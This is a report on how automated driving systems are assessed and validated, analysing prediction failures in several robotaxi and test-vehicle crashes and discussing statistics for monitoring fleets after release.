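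The manufacturer reports 10,000 simulated cut-ins with 200 collisions. It excuses 190 of these because its reference driver model also crashed, and it has corrected the software for the other ten. The assessor asks it to rerun the 190 with the other driver model in Regulation 157, and that model avoids 60 of the collisions. Those 60 are therefore acceptable only under the manufacturer's choice of model. Since the first model also crashed in real cut-ins that ordinary drivers handled without crashing, the manufacturer should explain or fix each type of collision among the 60.

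For the confirmatory tests, the proposed guidance lets an assessor choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, based on the claims in the safety case. If there is time for only 30 cut-ins on a track and they are chosen at random, passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The assessor learns more by picking cases close to the boundary between passing and failing, and having the manufacturer predict the smallest gap in each one beforehand. If the gaps on the track are up to 2 m shorter than predicted, perhaps 1,500 of the simulated passes will have margins too small to count as passes.

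| Part of the claim | Evidence to demand | Gap that should lead to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers' behaviour | Limits on their speed, braking and lane changes, with the traffic data behind them | Limits with no data, or data from a different kind of road |
| Early recognition | How often cars cut in when the forecast gave this a low probability, and how much warning the planner had | Only average forecast errors |
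| Range of cut-ins | Newly recorded cut-ins compared with the scenario set | No check against data from outside the set |
| Competent and careful driver | Reasons for the choice, and a list of every excused collision | A driver model chosen after the results were known |
| Traffic behind | Braking needed from following drivers, including slow ones | Following vehicles that only replay recordings |
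| Simulation | Predictions made before the track tests | Errors larger than the margins by which the vehicle passes |
| After release | A named person who must act when cut-ins exceed the limits | Nobody with authority to restrict the vehicle |

The proposed guidance supports several of these demands. It would judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and it treats none of these as sufficient alone. Ten thousand cut-ins on a straight, dry road would therefore not support a claim that includes wet bends. The guidance also calls for other road users in tests to show a broad range of real behaviour, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants statistically.

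Some gaps in the evidence can be handled by narrowing the claim instead of refusing approval. If the evidence is good in dry weather but thin in rain, the manufacturer can exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD), provided the vehicle can tell when it is raining. Narrowing the ODD doesn't help if the simulated traffic behind the vehicle can't react to it, because that fault affects the results in all weather.

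### Flexible arguments and fixed numbers

The same rules have to cover robotaxis, buses and motorway lorries, and no single cut-in test would suit all of them. A fixed test also encourages manufacturers to tune their vehicles to it. A wrong number in a regulation can stay there for years, whereas a safety case can change as evidence comes in.

People who favour numerical tests worry about who judges the argument. The manufacturer writes the claim, picks the comparison and produces most of the evidence, while the authority may have only a few specialists. Because countries recognise one another's approvals under Regulation 185, a lenient authority in one country can affect roads in many others. A common test would at least make any leniency visible. In comments on draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to relying on audits to show that a vehicle obeys another country's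 traffic laws, and wanted checks on real roads there. It also complained that the draft required vehicles to anticipate events but did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment.

Simple danger measures are informative, but no single one is good enough to decide an approval. The European Commission tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from US driving records. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either measure used alone would miss some dangerous driving and flag some safe driving.

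A safety case with a compulsory numerical part is probably the better arrangement. Authorities could agree on a few hundred cut-ins, run every motorway system through them with the same reference drivers, and publish the results. A manufacturer whose system scored poorly would have to explain why, and all manufacturers would still have to complete the rest of the case. Manufacturers would keep nearly all their design freedom, and assessors would gain a way to compare vehicles, which the 2026 rules don't provide.

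## Tracing crashes to wrong predictions

Once a vehicle is on the road, a crash can show that an assumption, a forecast or a scenario set was wrong. An investigator first has to find out where the error arose. A robotaxi that hits a bus may have failed to detect it, or may have tracked it accurately but forecast the wrong movement. Better sensors could help only with the first fault.

### Five questions to ask about a crash

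An investigator can follow the order in which the ADS processes information and finish with the other road user.

| Question | Finding that points to an error here |
|---|---|
| What did the ADS perceive, and when? | The other road user is missing from the log, appears late or is in the wrong place |
| How did the ADS classify them? | The label is wrong or keeps changing |
| What did it forecast? | Position and speed are right, but what happened next had little or no probability |
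| What did it plan? | The forecast included the danger, but the vehicle went ahead |
| What did the other party do? | Their action was outside the limits in the safety case |

The developer can then rerun the crash in simulation, correcting one stage at a time. If the crash no longer happens when the planner receives the other road user's true future path, the forecast contributed to it. This test can identify several contributing stages in the same crash, because correcting any one of them may be enough to prevent it.

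One wrong forecast doesn't prove the predictor is bad, since an action with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. If the planner carried on despite a 5% chance of that action, the fault probably lies with the planner. The investigator needs the probability the ADS assigned to the action that occurred, and records of similar encounters that ended safely.

Legal fault is a separate matter. The other driver may have broken the law in a way that the ADS should still have forecast.

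### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The most detailed public account of a wrong forecast is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, independently of NHTSA. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The ADS was driving, with a human operator at the wheel. The ADS detected the woman 5.6 s before impact and kept tracking her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

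| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the Uber's path | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane | None |
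| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Uber's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the Uber's lane | Suppresses braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the Uber's lane | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gradually |

The constant reclassification was so harmful because the software forecast an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, and it stopped using the earlier positions each time the label changed. Two positions half a second apart would have shown that the woman was moving sideways, but right after each change the software had only one to use.

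If a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane kept the same label for long enough, the software predicted that it would travel along that lane. The software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could sometimes predict that the person would cross if it had tracked them steadily as a pedestrian. Either a stable, correct label or a forecast that kept the earlier tracked positions might therefore have been enough to prevent the crash.

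The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 s before the crash. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 m. A correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

By 1.2 s before impact, only about 22 m remained. Uber had programmed the ADS to withhold braking for one second in an emergency, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the car covered about 19 m in that second. Even then, the ADS didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and braking that hard would at least have cut the impact speed sharply.

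The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road away from designated crossings, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. The behaviour was therefore foreseeable and known to Uber, even though the software had no goal for it.

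Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to treat crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact, from about 88 m away, and braked in time.

A simple test could have exposed the fault before the crash without putting anyone at risk. A tester takes a recording of someone crossing the road, changes the person's label several times a second and compares the forecasts with those from the unaltered recording. The person's movement is identical in both, so a forecast that jumps between "stationary" and "moving along the lane" reveals the fault.

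### Wrong forecasts about who will give way

On 14 February 2016, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The project's monthly report, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), explains that many right-hand lanes on this road are wide enough for two lines of traffic. The car had pulled towards the kerb, but sandbags around a manhole blocked its way. It let a few cars pass, then moved back towards the middle of the lane and hit the side of a bus coming from behind.

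The ADS in a Google self-driving car that hit a bus in Silicon Valley had detected the bus but wrongly predicted that it would yield. According to the accident report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), the approaching bus was also visible in the left mirror. Google later changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than cars.

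Testers could have exposed the error by repeating the manoeuvre at various gaps, with buses that yield and buses that hold their speed. They would also have needed recordings showing how often bus drivers make room for a car returning from the kerb. An average for all traffic could easily put the estimate for buses on the wrong side of the planner's threshold for going ahead.

An empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox made the opposite error and crashed in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car emerging from the side of the road seemed about to cross in front of the robotaxi, which slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car. The car instead stayed in the shoulder lane and stopped to let the robotaxi through. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car. Nobody was injured.

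Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane. Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph but doesn't explain why. Stopping distance may be the reason. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², a vehicle needs about 51 m to stop from 45 mph but only 18 m from 25 mph. At lower speeds, the robotaxi could therefore wait longer to see what the car would do.

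Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash and resumed service on slower routes two days later. It installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. The filing doesn't describe what changed in the software.

A general rule such as "assume that others won't yield" can't solve the problem. It would have kept Google's car out of the bus's way, but Zoox's robotaxi crashed because it forecast that the other driver wouldn't yield. A test for the Zoox fault would use pairs of scenarios that begin identically, with a car creeping forward for a few seconds. The car then stops in one scenario and pulls out in the other. The robotaxi can't tell at first which scenario it is in, so its plan during those seconds has to be safe in both. If the car pulled out in every scenario, swerving would have scored well.

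Wrongly predicting a conflict can also cause a rear-end crash. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles. Zoox reported that one vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. The other had wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane, and its braking led to the crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* also warned that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Testers can look for this fault by adding a close-following motorcycle to scenarios where the vehicle should not brake.

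### Cruise's left turn, June 2022

On 3 June 2022, a vehicle operated by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was turning left at a junction, across oncoming traffic and without a green arrow. A car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the ADS predicted that the car would turn right, into the road the Cruise vehicle was entering. The ADS braked hard to avoid a frontal collision and stopped in the junction. The other car left its lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise vehicle.

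The police found the other driver "at most fault" for driving too fast in a turn-only lane with a 25 mph limit. That seems reasonable, but the car's speed was also evidence against the forecast that it would turn right. Turning on a curve with a 10 m radius at 40 mph would need 32 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about four times what ordinary tyres can provide. To turn at a plausible 5 m/s², the driver would have had to slow to about 16 mph, which takes about 22 m even when braking at 6 m/s². If the car was closer to the turn than that and still travelling at 40 mph, it could not have made the turn. Cruise hasn't published the distance, so outsiders can't tell when the forecast became physically impossible.

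Cruise stopped its vehicles from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. It released new software on 6 July and determined that this version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. A suitable test would send cars along the turn lane at 15 to 50 mph, some turning and others going straight. It would check both the probabilities and whether the planner ever stops across the path of a car going too fast to turn.

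Cruise also noted that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. That total is weak evidence of how reliable the forecast was, because hardly any of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a turn-only lane. If 20 of them did, the failure rate in that situation was 5%. Cruise hasn't published how many did.

### Buses that bend and trucks towed backwards

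On 23 March 2023, a Cruise vehicle ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The ADS had seen both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section then blocked the ADS's view of the front one, and the bus began to slow. The ADS calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would keep moving with it, so it braked too late.

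The two sections did move together. The mistake was to infer the visible rear section's movement from the hidden front section, when the rear's slowing was good evidence that the front had slowed too.

Even a short delay matters at city speeds. Suppose a car is following a bus at 8 m/s with a gap of 8 m, and the bus brakes at 3 m/s². If the car starts braking half a second later, it can avoid a collision by slowing at about 2.2 m/s². If it starts two seconds later, it needs 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. These figures are illustrative, since Cruise published neither the gap nor the speeds.

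Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and installed a fix on all its vehicles two days after the crash. An ordinary test in which a bus pulls out and brakes could have missed the fault if the bus's front section stayed in view. The test also needs to vary when the front section disappears from view and how soon afterwards the bus brakes.

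Waymo's fault concerned a pickup truck being towed backwards. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling the pickup at an angle along a central turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. No one was injured.

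In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led the ADS to forecast the pickup's movement wrongly. Waymo hasn't published the forecast, but such an error could arise if the predictor expected vehicles to travel in the direction they point. For a pickup moving at 10 m/s and pointing 15° to one side of its actual path, the forecast would be 2.6 m too far sideways after one second and 5.2 m after two. The ADS could therefore wrongly predict that a blocked lane was about to clear.

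In the second collision, another Waymo car running the same software made the same mistake. Two human drivers would probably have interpreted the unusual towing arrangement differently. Waymo called such arrangements exceptionally rare, which may be true across all its driving, but once one was on the road in Phoenix, every Waymo car that came up behind it was at risk.

Waymo started installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January. A simulation could have exposed the fault by varying the angle of a towed vehicle and how far it sits to one side of the tow truck. Testers could also compare each forecast with the movement that follows. If a predictor repeatedly forecasts that a pickup will drift sideways and the pickup keeps going straight, the errors are all in the same direction. A system could use that pattern to give the forecast less weight and slow down, even for a type of vehicle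 that nobody had listed.

### Which assumption failed

The six crashes involved only a few false assumptions, although some also involved faults at other stages.

| Crash | Assumption that failed | Other faults or contributing factors | Time from crash to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Mountain View | The bus will yield | None known | Not stated |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | The other car won't yield | The plan was unsafe if the car stopped | 9 days |
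| Uber, Tempe | Objects in a lane move along it | Changing labels, suppressed braking, distracted operator | 9 months, when testing resumed |
| Cruise, left turn | A driver in a turn-only lane will turn | Other driver speeding, Cruise vehicle stopped in the junction | 33 days |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Linked sections move as one body, led by the hidden front | Late braking | 2 days |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Vehicles face the way they travel | None known | 9 days to start, 32 to finish |

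These assumptions all hold most of the time, which is why a predictor learns them or an engineer writes them in. For the same reason, average forecast errors would hardly reveal them. A developer can look for other such assumptions by listing what road users usually do and building scenarios that break each pattern, such as a car rolling backwards down a hill or a cyclist riding against traffic.

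### Crashes with other causes

Some recent crashes that resemble failed predictions are better classified as other kinds of failure. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas with an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) covers 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. NHTSA watched videos of all 16 and saw Avride's vehicles change lanes into other vehicles, fail to slow for vehicles ahead or entering the lane, and hit stationary objects. The agency suggested that the system might be inappropriately assertive.

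Wrong forecasts may have contributed to the lane-change crashes, but they can hardly explain hitting something that never moved. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the lane changes to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres performed "with high confidence". That confidence refers to the vehicle's own manoeuvre, and the filing doesn't include what the ADS had forecast for the other vehicles. Avride's remedy was to restrict sideways moves and block lane changes when the system identifies a possible conflict, so on this evidence the fault was most likely in planning. The recall covers 223 vehicles but addresses only these sideways moves, not the vehicles cutting in ahead, which a motorway system would also face.

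Zoox had a clear perception failure in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. A person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says a stationary or barely moving vehicle could lose track of someone lying right next to it, so a better predictor would not have helped.

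A collision with a child in Santa Monica is harder to classify. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and ran across the road between two vehicles, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo said that its car slowed to 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph (The Washington Times, 2026).

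The ADS could not have forecast the path of a child it couldn't see, but it could have allowed for the chance that someone would run out. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and is examining whether the car was cautious enough. Waymo's figures suggest that, with the same braking over the same distance, a slightly slower car approaching at less than about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. (Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is about 16².) The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

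Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers only the response after the child appeared, so it doesn't settle this. A careful person might already have been driving more slowly. The relevant test places hidden children beside queues at school time and scores both approach speed and braking.

In other crashes, another road user seems mainly responsible. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* includes a federal report of a January 2026 crash involving a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco. According to Zoox, an SUV ahead pulled into the parking lane, then swerved back without signalling as the Zoox vehicle approached. The Zoox vehicle braked hard and tried to steer away. Investigators should still ask what probability the ADS gave to the SUV's return, since drivers sometimes abandon a parking space.

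### What the public record leaves out

These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which the ADS had been engaged within the previous 30 s. Only a handful of these have a public explanation that identifies a wrong forecast. This doesn't mean wrong forecasts are rare, because for most of the other crashes the public cannot find out what the ADS forecast.

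The reporting order also misses some crashes. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that the agency examined hard braking by Zoox vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. One of the four had not been reportable. Near misses are even harder to find, because when a bus driver brakes in time to avoid hitting a robotaxi, there is usually no public record that the robotaxi made a wrong prediction.

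Companies write most of the available explanations. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Cruise's 2022 and 2023 filings and Waymo's towed-pickup filing mark it "NR" (not reported) and give their explanations elsewhere on the form. All three describe the circumstances as rare. None includes a second-by-second account like the one from Tempe, or the probability the ADS assigned to what happened.

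Accounts of the same crash can also leave different impressions. Zoox's recall filing concerns cars that encroach gradually from a driveway and then halt. Its public statement, quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, described the car in Las Vegas as "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. A slowly creeping car allows more time for prediction and leaves more doubt about what it will do than a fast one, which affects how serious the error looks. The federal crash report, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It gives the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, presumably after braking, although the fault is supposed to occur only above 40 mph.

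Whether a case becomes public as a recall can depend on negotiation with the regulator. Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that NHTSA had suggested informing the public about the left-turn crash through a recall notice, and that it had agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Zoox argued for months that its hard braking was not a defect before it filed a recall. If the regulator had been less insistent, both faults might have stayed out of the record.

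Independent investigations provide a check, but the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists only a few. Even in Tempe, the NTSB relied on Uber for the vehicle's data and the simulation of the repaired software. After the Mountain View crash, the consumer advocate John Simpson called for police to attend every crash involving a self-driving car and for companies to publish all the technical data and video.

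Publishing full crash records could expose trade secrets and the identities of people on the street, but a much smaller release would be enough to answer most of the questions here. For the ten seconds before each crash, a company could publish the other road user's position and label, the forecasts with their probabilities, and the vehicle's plan. It should also report how many similar encounters ended safely. Outsiders could then judge whether the predictor was bad or the crash was bad luck, and other developers could test their own vehicles for the same fault.

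## Checking behaviour after release

Ordinary service produces the records of safe encounters that a crash investigator needs, and it shows how people respond to the real vehicle without a script. A developer can use these records to check its assumptions about other road users and find out whether a repair worked. Crash totals are the best-known service data, but they are a slow way to do either.

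### Driverless fleets and human drivers

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

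The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The 82% comes from about 183 crashes, so its interval is narrower (79% to 85%). These intervals allow for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

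Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records for the same kinds of road, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own crash rates are fairly close (0.67 and 0.86).

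The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison, reading the crash reports and counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. By the same calculation as before, the interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The study relied on Waymo for its mileage data, so it is not fully independent, but it used a different benchmark and still found a large advantage.

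IIHS argues that patchy US reporting makes crash rates hard to compare, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. This probably lowers the injury figures, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Crash statistics also leave out other harm. The Verge Today mentions a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and federal crash data rarely include such events.

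Averaging over many software versions is a more serious problem for validation, because a release that introduces a new fault barely changes an average built up over years. Koopman cites the school-bus violations as proof in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

### Striking and being struck

Waymo's injury crashes differ in type from those of human drivers. The table gives the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

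| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

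Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total but only about a sixth of the human total. The table doesn't show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit by it. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, does show this for the crashes it counted. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

A rough calculation suggests that the main thing left to explain is why Waymo's cars are struck from behind. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers would be expected to strike another vehicle in about half of the 169 crashes, or 85, and be struck in the rest. If the 91% reduction also applied here, Waymo's cars would have struck another vehicle in about 8 of their 88 crashes. They would have been struck in the other 80, only slightly fewer than the 85 expected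 for human drivers. The two studies cover different crashes and periods, so this is only an indication.

A struck vehicle may still have started the conflict, for example by braking for no good reason. If Waymo's cars did that often, other drivers would probably hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars, and neither comparison shows this. But the rear-end figures depend on how following drivers react, so they are worth checking separately after every change to the vehicle's braking.

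### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended. The planner already had a rule against holding up buses, which had not caused this behaviour before but became unsafe when the release changed the predictions it received.

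Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past a school bus's stop arm. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The December recall of 3,067 vehicles formally covered this repair and brought no further software.

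Cameras on its buses gave the Austin school district evidence independent of Waymo's. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations, which brought the count to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

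The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours. Waymo refused, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Koopman adds that in many of the videos the Waymo cars never visibly slowed, which the recall report's explanation doesn't cover. A repair for cars that stop and then move off could work perfectly without fixing either problem.

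NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into the repair on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will also look for the causes of the incidents after the repair date, which make up most of those it has identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

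This finding means that the repair did not end the violations. The repair may still have made them less frequent, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this reply. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations over seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and November. Receiving none is good evidence of improvement, provided that schools and police were still watching as closely. However, the improvement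 may be due to changes made in 2026 rather than the November 2025 repair that NHTSA is examining.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

A developer should check whether a repair worked by counting how often the vehicle meets the situation and how often it fails. Suppose repaired cars meet 300 stopped school buses and behave correctly every time. If the encounters are independent, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the cars fail in no more than about 1% of encounters. This limit comes from applying RAND's formula for fatalities to encounters instead of miles, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.

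If a fleet has no violations in 300 encounters with stopped school buses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A single violation in the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. A fleet that met 200 stopped buses every school day could have a 1% failure rate and illegally pass an average of two a day. A clean record also may not show that the repair had any effect. If the old software failed in 0.5% of encounters, it would have about a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a violation.

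Violations per mile is a poor measure here because most miles driven involve no school bus. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, meets 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes ten. In the summer holidays it drives just as far but meets none, so its violations per mile fall to zero even though the software is still faulty. Expanding into a city at night would also lower the figure. The rate per encounter stays at 1% until someone fixes the fault.

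Dividing violations by the number of vehicles creates a similar problem. Koopman divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, and estimates about 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, and if it meets twelve times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two rates per encounter are about equal. Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, but it didn't give the number of encounters either. Even if the rates per encounter were equal, Waymo's cars would not meet Koopman's own standard, which is a careful and competent driver in the same situation.

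The count of encounters should draw on more than the vehicle's logs, since a car that fails to recognise a school bus won't log the encounter. Koopman notes that the Austin district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Matching the buses' stops against the cars' positions would reveal encounters that the ADS missed. The sample should also include buses approaching from the opposite direction, buses half hidden by traffic, and roads where other drivers fail to stop, because even three hundred encounters behind cars that have already stopped would test very little.

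### Closed motorway lanes and hand signals

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. It restricted motorway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

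California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed its motorway ban two days later, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, and its published benchmark leaves out motorways. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Its pause in motorway driving is the kind of restriction Koopman had wanted for school buses.

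The three incidents in one day also suggest that incidents are not independent of one another. If they occurred independently at the observed rate of eight in 37 days, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in 700 days. A shared cause is much more likely, since cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure. Successes can share a cause too, so 300 cars passing one well-marked closure don't amount to 300 independent tests.

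The recall over manual traffic control was filed on the same day, but Waymo had finished updating the cars for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal. Checking that repair means counting encounters with people directing traffic, including those where something briefly hides the officer, as happened before the collision that prompted the recall.

### Signs that appear before crashes

Injury crashes are so rare that a change in their rate takes a long time to detect. As a rough guide, a 20% rise can be distinguished from chance after enough driving to expect about 100 events at the old rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that takes about 150 million miles, more than half of its total driverless mileage by June 2026. If the same fleet recorded 50 dangerously close cut-ins a week, Waymo could detect a 20% rise in those within two weeks.

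Developers monitor leading indicators, usually near misses and hard braking, which happen more often than crashes and tend to precede them. To check interaction, they should also record how other road users behave around the vehicle, since that behaviour may change even when the software doesn't.

| Indicator, counted per encounter | Possible change in other people | Possible change in the vehicle or its surroundings |
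|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins that leave less than a second's gap | Drivers have learned that it gives way | It leaves larger gaps than before |
| Hard braking by the driver behind | Drivers follow it more closely | It brakes later or more sharply |
| Drivers who refuse to make room at a merge | Drivers expect it to back down | It tries to enter smaller gaps |
| Pedestrians who step out in front of it | People trust it to stop | It serves busier streets |

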